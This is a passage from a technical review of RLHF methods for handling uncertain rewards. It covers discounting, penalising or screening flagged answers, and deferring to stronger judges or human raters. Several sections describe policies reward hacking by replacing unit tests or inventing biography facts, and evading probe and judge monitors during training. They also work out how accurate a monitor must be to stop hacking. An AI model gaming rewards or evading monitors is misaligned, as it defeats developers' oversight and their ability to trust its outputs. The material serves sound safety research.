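AdvPO's adversary must choose one set of weights from this region for the whole policy. Weights that underrate one answer may overrate another, so the errors partly cancel. Suppose that two equally likely answers have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), M is the identity matrix and b = 1. With a separate adversary for each answer, each reward falls by 1, and so does the average. A single adversary works with the average features, (0.5, 0.5), and can lower the average reward by only about 0.71. AdvPO also subtracts the average features of a set of acceptable reference answers, so the discount grows only as the policy's answers move away from the reference answers.

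Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 and human labellers compare policies in pairs. On summarisation, AdvPO won 75% of comparisons against ordinary training and lost 18%. On dialogue it won 31% and lost 20%, with the rest tied. It also beat a version that used the same uncertainty measure but discounted each answer separately, by 67% to 30% on summarisation. The reference answers account for some of AdvPO's lead. It beat ordinary training with reference answers by only 55% to 39%, and it beat a version of itself without them by 74% to 17%.

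Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the opposite complaint. They prove that, in a simplified version with one shared adversary, the correction to each training update points in the same direction for all answers, so it does not distinguish reliable scores from unreliable ones. They return to treating answers separately, but discount each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average for answers to the same prompt. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely.

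SignCert-PO calculates the smallest change Δ in the reward model's last-layer weights that would flip the sign of an answer's advantage. It then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. If Δ is four times ε, the answer keeps 75% of its effect on training. If Δ is half of ε, the effect reverses.

Ono and colleagues tested the main approaches on summarisation and general instructions. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a larger model preferred each policy's answer to a human-written reference answer.

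| Training method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Undiscounted reward | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| UWO | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
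| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

UWO did worse than no discount in all four summarisation settings. On instruction following, training without a discount made the policy worse, while UWO left it about where it started. UWO therefore prevented the decline, but a developer could have done the same by not training the policy.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages UWO. To keep total model size equal, Ono and colleagues gave it three smaller reward models, and Coste and colleagues had found three noticeably worse than four or five. However, UWO still compared poorly with larger reward models in the Pythia 1B summarisation test. Ono and colleagues also chose each method's settings using the judge that later graded it, an advantage that all the methods would lack in a real project.

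### Making uncertain answers harder to move towards

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward alone and multiply each answer's contribution to the KL penalty by the variance of its reward. Moving towards an uncertain answer then costs more. They give the resulting policy as proportional to

π_ref · e^(r / (β · variance))

so the variance divides the reward instead of reducing it by subtraction. With a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 2.84, the formula gives the ibuprofen answer a 1.5-fold boost at β = 1. This is weaker than the 3.3-fold boost from plain averaging, but it is still a boost.

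The formula only approximates the exact solution. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt cannot change which policy is best, but it changes the formula's result when variances differ. The exact solution uses the same expression, but first subtracts from every reward a baseline chosen so that the probabilities sum to one.

In a simulation by Banerjee and colleagues, using variance information reduced the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%. The policy divided its probability among three options, and the estimated rewards were drawn at random 1,000 times. The simulation involved no language model and supplied the true variances.

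They also trained 80 policies per method on language models. With GPT-2 and an ensemble of ten reward models, the share of policies that did worse than the starting policy dropped from 29% to 5%. In the six other settings, the largest drop was from 36% to 7% and the smallest was from 29% to 24%. Average reward was statistically the same with and without the variance information, so the method only made results more consistent. Those six settings were also unusually favourable to the method. A language model gave a range of plausible scores for each answer, the training reward was drawn at random from that range, and the true reward was its midpoint. The errors therefore had a known variance and no systematic bias, which is rarely true of a learned reward model.

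### What can go wrong with a discount

If the eight reward models were right and the ibuprofen answer was safe for this patient, the discounted reward of −0.46 would still train the policy away from it. The same can happen to any good answer that looks unlike the training data, since an ensemble's disagreement doesn't show which models are right. Stronger discounts make this worse. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, λ = 10 worked best, while λ = 50 stopped the policy from learning a stable strategy. However, λ may not need precise tuning, since Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values worked about equally well. Reference answers, as in AdvPO, also give the policy a direction in which to improve without a heavy discount.

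Small ensembles estimate variance poorly, and this problem is harder to fix. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimate from five models has a typical relative error of about 71%, assuming normally distributed scores. If a developer picked five of the ten ibuprofen models at random, they would have a 22% chance of leaving out both models that disagree with the other eight. All five would then score the answer +2, the variance would be zero, and every rule would give the full reward. Methods that use a single reward model avoid this sampling error, but they depend on the model's features or predicted spread being informative.

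Even a precisely estimated variance can misstate the reward's error. If the variance is half what it should be, UWO at λ = 0.5 gives the ibuprofen answer +0.49 instead of −0.22, and the policy moves towards that answer. Sun and colleagues found that their ensemble's uncertainty was about the same on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese as on familiar chat data, so it would have given no extra discount on the unfamiliar data. The training labels may be part of the cause. Hahami and colleagues point out that ordinary preference data records a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same win, and recommend training on graded confidence instead. Tuning λ can correct a variance that is uniformly too large or too small, but not one whose error varies between answers.

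In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) calibrate the reward model's uncertainty about each answer. The model predicts a range of scores, and they use held-out examples to set the range's width so that it contains the true score 90% of the time. They are concerned with GRPO, a common training method that subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In their example, a prompt asks for a brief tip. A helpful answer scores 8, a padded one mistakenly scores 20, and the average of the group's four answers is 9. GRPO then gives the padded answer an advantage of +1.66 and the helpful one an advantage of −0.15.

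The method multiplies each advantage by signal/(signal + noise), where noise comes from the width of the answer's range and signal is the variation in the group that noise does not explain. A very wide range brings the padded answer's advantage close to zero. But the method keeps the original average of 9, so the helpful answer is still below average and training pushes it down. Discounting the reward before averaging would avoid this. If the discount lowered the padded answer's score from 20 to 5, the average would fall to 5.25 and the helpful answer would be above it.

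Pan and colleagues show that their uncertainty measure identifies accurate scores better than rival measures. On the least uncertain half of the test examples, the predictions explained 54.3% of the variation in true scores on one dataset, compared with 52.7% for the best alternative. On another dataset, the figures were 98.5% and 95.5%. They did not test whether using the measure produces better policies. Their calibration also assumes that new answers resemble the held-out examples, but training steadily moves the policy's answers away from them.

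All of these methods need uncertainty to be high where the reward is wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* states this formally, assuming that the expected error in the reward is at most some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. With that assumption built in, its discount cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple grid worlds. The assumption fails when all the reward models make the same error, because their spread is then zero and the method applies no discount.

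## Penalising or dropping flagged samples

A discount needs a graded measure of doubt, but many flags are only on or off. With such a flag, a training pipeline can penalise the sample by subtracting a fixed amount from its reward, which treats the answer as bad, or screen it by leaving it out of the update, which treats the answer's quality as unknown. Nearly all the evidence on this choice comes from monitors that flag suspected reward hacking, where a correct flag means the answer is bad.

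### Two ways to change an update

GRPO measures each answer's advantage against the rest of its group, so penalising or dropping one flagged answer also changes the advantages of the others.

In the coding environment that Wong and colleagues built, a program earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests. A loophole lets the program replace the tests with its own, so a hack can also earn 3.5. Suppose a group contains one hack, one correct program and two wrong ones, and the monitor flags the hack. The advantages are then:

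| Answer | No response | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 6 | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged hack | +1.00 | −0.58 | −1.41 | none |
| Correct program | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| Each wrong program | −1.00 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.71 |

If the flag is ignored, training reinforces the hack as strongly as the correct program. A penalty of 3, the usual size in these experiments, cancels the hack's reward from the tests, so training treats it like any other wrong program. Screening removes the hack's reward from the group and its gradient from the update, although in this implementation the hack still counts towards the KL penalty.

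If the group has no correct program, a penalty of 3 leaves all four answers with a reward of 0.5. Every advantage is then zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Screening has the same result, so it shrinks the batch by more than the number of flagged answers. A penalty of 6 pushes the policy away from the hack, but also towards the three wrong programs.

A false alarm does more damage under a penalty than under screening. If the flagged answer were a second correct program, a penalty of 3 would give it an advantage of −0.58 and train the policy away from it, while screening would only discard it. Both methods increase the advantage of a missed hack. Suppose two of the four answers are hacks, the other two are wrong, and the monitor catches one hack. The missed hack's advantage rises from +1 to +1.73 under a penalty of 3 and to +1.41 under screening, because it no longer shares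 the top score.

As with a discount, the pipeline should apply a penalty before it computes the group's average, as Wu and Tang (2026) do in *From Rebound to Remedy*. Otherwise the correct program in the table would stay at +1 instead of rising to +1.73.

### Ten runs per method

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, in three environments: the coding problems, the medical questions with leading suggestions, and a task of writing short biographies. The biography reward weighted the number of facts twice as heavily as their accuracy, and the model learned to invent facts. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds, for 400 steps on coding and medicine and 200 on biographies, with 256 answers per step. They counted a coding run as hacked if hacks came to outnumber correct programs, or if the share of correct programs fell below half its original level.

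The coding probe was trained on general examples of deception and sycophancy. The judge, the much larger Qwen3 235B, was given a general description of reward hacking that did not mention the loophole. On a set of test answers, the probe caught 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged about 10% of clean answers, while the judge caught 67% and wrongly flagged 3.5%.

Neither the judge nor the probe worked well as a penalty, and in most runs the policy still hacked. Policies trained against the judge were slightly better at coding than the original model but far worse than policies trained without the loophole. Those trained against the probe were slightly worse than the original model.

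Part of the reason is that the monitors became less accurate as the policies learned to evade them. This happened across the runs with a probe penalty. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the first three runs that used it. Three other judges not used in training lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the same runs, so using a second judge afterwards may not reveal the problem.

### How good a monitor has to be

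Simple arithmetic helps explain why the simulated monitors, with their random mistakes, did at least as well as the real ones. With a 90% accurate simulated monitor and a penalty of 3, honest attempts pay better than hacks. The average rewards are

hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 · 3 = 0.8

trying: 0.5 + 0.35 · 3 − 0.1 · 3 = 1.25

The 0.35 is roughly the share of problems the policy could solve when hacking usually took off, and the last term is the loss from false alarms.

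The same calculation works for other monitors. If a monitor catches a share r of hacks and wrongly flags a share f of honest attempts, and the penalty is P, trying pays better on average when the policy solves more than

1 − (P/3) · (r − f)

of the problems. Using the monitors' accuracy before training, this gives:

| Monitor | r | f | Solve rate needed, penalty of 3 | Solve rate needed, penalty of 6 |
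|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 0.90 | 0.10 | 20% | 0% |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 0.70 | 0.30 | 60% | 20% |
| Judge | 0.67 | 0.035 | 36% | 0% |
| Probe | 0.51 | 0.10 | 59% | 17% |
| Probe with a lower threshold | 0.88 | 0.40 | 52% | 3% |

At a solve rate of 35%, a penalty of 3 from the probe was probably too weak to stop hacking even if the policy had never learned to evade it. The judge's result is harder to explain this way, because it should have clearly beaten the 70% simulated monitor but didn't. The formula assumes r is fixed, which is true only for a simulated monitor, because the policy can learn which hacks the judge misses.

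The incentive to hack is also stronger on the hardest problems than an average solve rate suggests. On a problem the policy never solves, trying is worth 0.2 under the 90% monitor and hacking is still worth 0.8.

### Easier problems

If models hack because they rarely earn reward by solving problems honestly, easier problems should reduce hacking. Wong and colleagues replaced their standard coding set, on which the original model solved 20% of problems, with an easier one on which it solved 49%. Without any monitor, the share of runs in which the model hacked dropped from 100% to 60%, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the hacking.

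Because easier problems differ from hard ones in other ways, Wu and Tang also kept the problems the same and capped the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update. Lowering the cap from 50 to 10 made two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, start hacking successfully sooner. Easier problems alone were enough to keep Phi-4-mini from hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still hacked.

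### Raising the pressure

A developer can also make the penalty heavier, lower the threshold for a flag, or make the penalty proportional to the monitor's score. Wong and colleagues compared these changes by dividing the average penalty by the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps, before hacking emerged. Fewer runs tended to hack when this ratio was larger, with a correlation of −0.65. Light or infrequent penalties did not stop hacking, because hacking still earned more reward even with the occasional penalty, so the policy didn't have to evade the monitor.

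More pressure was also associated with more evasion. For probes, evasion was measured by comparing the probe's score for the same answer on the trained policy's activations and on the original model's. The score fell further when the penalty made up more of the reward, but the correlation was only −0.24. The evidence that pressure suppresses hacking is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it causes evasion.

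With the heaviest penalties, which were proportional to the probe's score and had a maximum of twice the reward for passing the tests, 40% of runs degenerated into useless answers. With a maximum penalty of 6, a correct program with a probe score of 0.6 gets a reward of 3.5 − 3.6 = −0.1. A program that doesn't attempt the problem but has a probe score of 0.03 gets 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32, so training favours the second program. Such collapses were rare overall, occurring in 12 of 670 runs.

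Another failure was harder to see because the probe's false alarms fell as it got worse at detecting hacks. In one run with a low probe threshold, the policy never hacked, but the probe flagged about 60% of its answers at the start and almost none by the end. When the researchers tested the probe on known hacks using the trained policy's activations, it caught 48% of them, down from 89% before training. A monitor used for training can therefore become much less useful for later checks, even when the policy never hacks during the run.

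The form of a graded penalty also matters. Wu and Tang scored each answer by how strongly the model's activations matched a pattern associated with taking shortcuts. One version subtracts an amount from the rewards of answers with above-average scores. The other multiplies those rewards by a factor that falls as the score rises. After training Phi-4-mini with the loophole, they measured these rates:

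| Training method | Answers that hacked | Problems solved with the loophole closed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Penalty by subtraction | 64.8% | 4.2% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Penalty by multiplication | 24.9% | 12.0% |

Subtraction takes the same amount from a hack that earned 3.5 as from a wrong program that earned 0.5, while multiplication takes seven times as much from the hack. The strength of the penalty also mattered a great deal. At strength 1, the multiplicative method left 84% of answers hacking, probably because a score one standard deviation above average only lowers a hack's reward from 3.5 to 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for a wrong program. At strength 2, the setting in the table, the same hack gets −1.62.

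The multiplicative penalty did little harm in an environment without the loophole, where Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with the penalty and 15.2% without it. On Qwen3-4B, the penalty cut hacking from 79.0% to 18.1%. That is a large reduction, but 18.1% is still far more hacking than most developers would accept.

### What screening leaves in

Wong and colleagues expected screening to produce less evasion than a penalty, since a flagged answer that is screened out contributes no reward signal. Screening did produce less evasion with probes. The probe's scores did not drift under screening, although some runs still hacked with answers that the probe would have missed from the start. Screening brought no benefit with judges, probably because a judge reads only the text of an answer and not the activations, which can drift. A hack whose text gets past the judge earns the full reward whether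 flagged answers are screened out or penalised.

Screening can fail even when every label is correct. With a perfect monitor that removed every hack, four of the ten coding runs still ended in hacking. A program counted as a hack only if it replaced the tests and also failed the real ones. Some programs replaced the tests but solved the problem anyway, so they stayed in the training data with full reward. Others tried to replace the tests and failed. Training could therefore keep reinforcing test replacement, and screening provided no training signal against it. A penalty at least makes hacks score lower than correct programs in the same group.

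A flag for attempted cheating would cover these cases. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built one from 173,561 coding attempts by Qwen3-8B, labelling whether each attempt used a shortcut separately from whether the shortcut worked. It then measured how often a monitor scored a shortcut attempt above an honest attempt at the same problem, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. On problems where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained only on successful cheating did this 13% to 65% of the time, while those trained on all attempts did it at least 96% of the time.

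When Jiang and colleagues used their probe as a strong penalty, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the probe remained accurate as the policy changed. This is much better than Wong and colleagues achieved with their probe penalty. But Jiang and colleagues trained their probe on labelled shortcuts from the same kind of task, and a developer who doesn't yet know what the policy will exploit has no such examples.

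### Better monitors in the other environments

Four judges were similarly accurate on the test answers before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of coding problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

Wong and colleagues then combined their improvements in the other two environments. They lowered the thresholds so that the monitors caught more hacks, and replaced the hardest prompts with easier ones. They also used a stronger judge for penalties and used the probes for screening instead of penalties.

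On the medical questions, the basic probe penalty had not reduced hacking. The improved version cut it by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole, and performance fell by only 1.2 points. The improved judge cut hacking by 23.2 points with no effect on performance. The probe's improvement depended on a new threshold, which caught 75% of hacks instead of 18% but also flagged 48% of clean answers on the test set, up from 10%.

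On biographies, the improved judge eliminated hacking, a drop of 86.2 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. That probe had caught 68% of hacks on the test set but only about 30% of the ones that emerged in training. Even with the successful judge, only 32% of the policy's factual claims were correct, compared with 49% for a policy trained without the extra weight on detail. The researchers also chose the probe thresholds for both environments using examples of the hacks they were trying to prevent, so a developer facing an unknown hack should expect somewhat worse results.

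### Why the earlier results were better

In December 2025, Wong and colleagues had published a smaller study of the same model and coding loophole, in which penalties looked much more effective. A probe penalty prevented hacking in all three runs that used it, even though the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. Across all monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. Screening preserved slightly more learning, with a solve rate 2.3 percentage points higher than penalties at equal monitor accuracy.

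| | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per method | 3 | 10 |
| Training steps for coding | 200 | 400 |
| Examples used to train the main probe | Hacks from the same kind of coding task | General deception and sycophancy |
| Judge's instructions | Named specific ways to cheat the tests | Described reward hacking in general |
| Probe penalty | No runs hacked | Most runs hacked |
| Screening with perfect labels | 0.9% of answers hacked | 4 of 10 runs hacked |

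The change in the probe's training data probably explains most of the difference in its results. The later study also tested a probe trained on hacks from the coding task, and this probe again suppressed hacking. In repeats of the three training runs that had supplied its examples, the model never hacked and the probe's scores did not drift. On seven new seeds the probe still suppressed hacking, but its scores for the same answers fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The December result therefore seems to hold for a monitor already trained on examples of the hack, but developers seldom have such a monitor when a hack first appears.

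The judge had a similar advantage in December. It caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks during training, although its overall accuracy was only about 50% because it flagged so many clean answers. Penalising the answers it flagged still gave some protection, but screening them out failed in two of three runs. In one December run with a probe, screening removed more than half of the answers, and the few missed hacks then dominated the updates.

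Longer training and more seeds probably explain the change in the perfect-label result. Attempted hacks were already increasing under screening in the December experiments, and another 200 steps gave these attempts time to become successful. With only three seeds, a failure that affects four runs in ten has about a one in five chance of not appearing.

The team's claims had become more cautious by the November version. A workshop paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), reported that the best methods caused no significant increase in hacking. In an early abstract of the later study, Wong and colleagues wrote that better monitors cut hacking from 70–100% to 0%. In the November version, they claim only that some of the methods return hacking to its level before training.

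### Learning the hack in a removable part

Stronger monitors still miss some kinds of cheating. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which Wong also worked on, tested a monitor that was deliberately limited in this way. In the main task, an arithmetic game, Qwen3-8B could cheat in several ways, and the monitor detected only one of them. A penalty eliminated the detectable kind, so the run would have looked clean to a developer relying on the monitor, but the policy then cheated in an undetected way on about 26% of its attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Penalties and screening both failed in the same way in six simpler environments with a much smaller model.

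Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and controls which part of the network learns from each answer. They add two sets of new parameters to the model. Unflagged answers update both sets, while flagged answers update only the second, at double strength. The developer removes the second set after training, so flagged answers are effectively screened out for the parameters that remain. But the policy keeps the second set while it generates training answers, so, unlike under screening, it can keep earning reward from the detectable hack and has less to gain from finding another.

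Before the removal, the policy used the detectable hack on up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, hacking of every kind was close to zero, and the policy solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the original model. When the researchers updated both sets on every answer and then removed one, 22% of attempts were hacks, so the drop to near zero depended on the routing.

Models trained with this method often learned the intended task less well than models trained with a penalty, partly because some useful skills end up in the parameters that the developer removes. The method can also fail if the undetected hacks have little in common with the detected ones. Ward and colleagues chose environments where they knew that penalties would fail, so their results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. They suggest weighing the risk of undetected hacking against the loss in performance,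 and note that a developer with several monitors can use some for penalties and others for routing.

### From suspected hacks to uncertain rewards

None of these experiments flagged answers for uncertainty alone, such as a wide spread between reward models' scores, but the GRPO update would treat such a flag the same way. A penalty would still push the policy away from flagged answers, screening would still shrink the batch, and an overrated answer that escaped the flag would still benefit when competing answers were dropped. A penalty would also reward the policy for finding answers on which the reward models agree, whether or not the models are right.

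The case for penalising is much weaker, however. A correct hacking flag means the answer is bad and deserves a lower reward, but a correct uncertainty flag means only that the reward is unknown, and the answer may be fine. In the earlier calibration example, 170 of 200 answers with a similar spread to the ibuprofen answer turned out to be good. Penalising all 200 would train the policy away from 170 good answers to discourage 30 bad ones. Making the flag more sensitive, which helped against hacking, would penalise even more good answers.

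Dropping a sample with an uncertain reward is a safer default than penalising it, since dropping doesn't assume that the answer is bad. But uncertain answers are often unfamiliar, so dropping them limits the policy to learning from answers that the reward model can already score with confidence. This limitation matters less when the flagged answers are reward hacks. If the uncertainty is epistemic, a better judge could supply the missing score and the pipeline could keep the sample.

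## Asking a stronger judge or a person during training

When a training pipeline defers a judgement, it keeps the policy's answer but has a stronger judge or a person score it. The policy plays no part in the deferral, unlike a system that asks for help before it acts.

The new score may not be an improvement. If the pipeline defers a share s of its judgements, its overall accuracy changes by

s · (answerer's accuracy on the deferred cases − reward model's accuracy on the same cases)

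Only the answerer's accuracy on the flagged cases matters. A judge can help if it is more accurate than the original reward estimate on those cases and do harm if it is less accurate, regardless of which is more accurate on average.

### A judge for uncertain pairs

Xu and colleagues built this kind of deferral into reinforcement learning. Their preference model, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on 6,766 human comparisons, produces a raw score gap g for each pair of answers. Its uncertainty score is

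u = √(1 + 10·v)

where v grows with the pair's distance from the training data. The model reports g/u as the gap. A familiar pair has a u close to 1. If g is 2.8 and u is 1.4, the reported gap is 2.0, so the uncertainty already works as a mild discount.

When u exceeds a threshold, the pipeline sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model from early 2025 that reasons through the comparison before giving a verdict. The pipeline then replaces the reported gap with +2 if the answer wins, −2 if it loses and 0 for a tie, regardless of the margin.

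An answer's advantage is its average gap over the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the ibuprofen question, and the preference model puts the "it's fine" answer ahead of the others by 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5. Its advantage is 1.2. Now the pair with the pharmacist answer, where the gap was 1.2, goes to the judge, and the judge prefers the pharmacist answer. The ibuprofen answer's advantage becomes

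(−2 + 0.9 + 1.5) / 3 = 0.13

The pharmacist answer's advantage rises by 1.07, the same amount the ibuprofen answer's advantage fell. Training still reinforces the ibuprofen answer slightly, because the judge corrected only one of its three comparisons. If the judge reviewed all three and rejected the ibuprofen answer each time, that answer's advantage would be −2.

### What the judge added

Xu and colleagues tested the routing on two sets of response pairs with known winners. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and RM-Bench tests whether an attractive style misleads the reward model. As a control, they sent the judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

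| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Seconds, uncertain | Seconds, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 | 107 |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 | 208 |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 | 361 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 | 541 |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 | 1,113 |
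| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 | 518 |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 | 1,979 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 | 2,615 |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 | 5,642 |

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 24% of pairs to the judge gave about two-thirds of the improvement from sending every pair, compared with less than a fifth when pairs were chosen at random.

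The judge took longer on uncertain pairs. With 24% of pairs sent to the judge, each uncertain pair added about 0.60 seconds to the run, compared with 0.35 for a random pair, so the number of calls understates how long routing by uncertainty takes. Even so, sending 9.2% of pairs by uncertainty reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random routing needed 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

On ordinary chat, routing by uncertainty scored 98.3% at the largest budget, higher than the judge alone (95.5%) or the preference model alone (95.8%). The two models made different mistakes, and the flag mostly picked out pairs that the judge got right. On safety, uncertainty routing scored 90.0% at the same budget, below the 91.6% for random routing. The preference model's remaining safety errors were evidently on pairs that resembled its training data, so the flag missed them and they never reached the judge.

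The gains shrank when Xu and colleagues used the scores to train an 8-billion-parameter policy on 19,456 prompts with four answers each. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy's win rate against an older GPT-4 rose from 24.5% to 28.1% without the judge, and to 29.8% when 18% of pairs went to the judge. Random routing gave 28.5%. Each figure has a margin of about plus or minus two points, so the judge's contribution could be noise. On AlpacaEval, another instruction-following test, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 25.4% to 26.5%, compared with 26.0% for random routing. Uncertainty routing beat random routing at all three budgets on both tests, which is some evidence of a real but small effect. Nobody trained a policy with the judge scoring every pair, so it isn't clear how much there was to gain.

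A threshold of 1.30 sent 42.5% of RewardBench pairs to the judge but only 9% of the pairs in policy training. A developer therefore can't use a benchmark to estimate how much the judge will cost during training.

*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* chooses among several reward models instead of relying on a larger model. It first estimates from preference data where each reward model is reliable, then updates those estimates during training. Because it picks one reward model for each answer, each answer needs only one score.

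### Setting the threshold from human labels

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a way to set a confidence threshold so that the resulting labels match human judgement at a chosen rate. A threshold of 1.30 on u gives no indication of that rate. The user picks a target, such as 85% agreement with the human majority, and supplies a few hundred human-labelled comparisons. The procedure starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step it counts the judge's disagreements with people and computes an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. It stops before the bound exceeds the permitted 15%.

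For example, if the judge is confident enough to decide 200 of the labelled cases and gets 20 wrong, the observed error rate is 10%, but the 90% upper confidence bound on the true error rate is about 13%. The threshold therefore meets a target of 85% agreement but not 90%.

The judge's own stated probability was too high to be a good measure of its confidence, so Jung and colleagues prompted the judge up to five times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and averaged its predictions. They also arranged three judges from cheapest to most expensive. The cheapest judge decides a case when its confidence is high enough, and otherwise the case goes to the next judge.

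On real chatbot conversations with a target of 85% agreement with people, the cascade decided 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4, the strongest judge, made only 17.5% of the decisions. When GPT-4 judged every case, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. With five prompts per judge, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once per case. With one prompt per judge, it cost 66% as much as GPT-4 and still decided 61% of cases.

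The guarantee holds on average across the decided cases and assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. It also held in a test where the labelled answers came from different chatbots than the new answers. Jung and colleagues did not try the pipeline in reinforcement learning, where it would probably need fresh labels as the policy changes.

### When a person is the better answerer

When every judge has declined a case, the natural next step is to send it to a person. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, shows how narrow the human advantage can be. It compared an AI rater with crowdworkers on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI rater searched the web and answered 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of answers that matched the most common one.

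The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. A majority vote among several people reached 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. Handing over just those sentences changed the overall accuracy by

(280 / 1,918) · (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

which took it to 89.3%. Handing over every sentence would have lowered it by seven points. The gain disappeared once the threshold rose to about 74%, since people were then replacing AI labels that were better than their own.

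That is a lot of work for 1.6 points. At 5.5 ratings per sentence and about 25 ratings an hour, the 280 sentences take roughly 61 hours and yield a net 30 extra correct labels. Jain and colleagues also picked the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on a new batch.

They then tried nine ways of giving raters AI help on the uncertain sentences. Only showing search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly improved accuracy. This evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and did no harm when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right but made raters less accurate when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns of the same problem, where a rater always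 gives in to a persuasive explanation.

Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the uncertain sentences were decided by majority vote among people who were shown evidence. Some of the increase may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided individuals from the same pool scored 82.7%, up from 75.1%. The evidence no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate than they were unaided. A developer who sets the routing and the assistance only at the start of a long labelling project will probably end up with the wrong settings.

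### Spending a limited number of questions

Even when people are good judges, it is too expensive to ask them about more than a tiny share of a pipeline's answers. Active learning is the practice of choosing which answers to have labeled. It usually aims to improve the reward model, which then scores everything else, so one human label can affect many samples. When Xu and colleagues routed a pair to a judge, the judgment corrected only that pair.

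In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used disagreement to choose which questions to ask. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. One hundred small scoring heads predict which answer a person would prefer in each pair, and the pipeline requests a label for the pair where their predictions vary most. This variance is the epistemic term from the ibuprofen comparison. In one example, the task is to identify the sentiment of a sentence. The least useful pair is "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most useful is "positive" and "Neutral".

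Asghari and colleagues' pipeline updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 answers. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it trained a 9-billion-parameter policy that matched one trained on 200,000 with the standard method. Asking about uncertain pairs explains only part of this reduction in labels, because the pipeline also kept asking about the current policy's answers, while the standard method collected all its comparisons from the starting policy. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but they extrapolate from runs a fifth as long.

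Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that asking about uncertain pairs of answers was worse than asking about random ones. They had 30 language models answer each prompt, chose one pair to label, and trained new models on the results.

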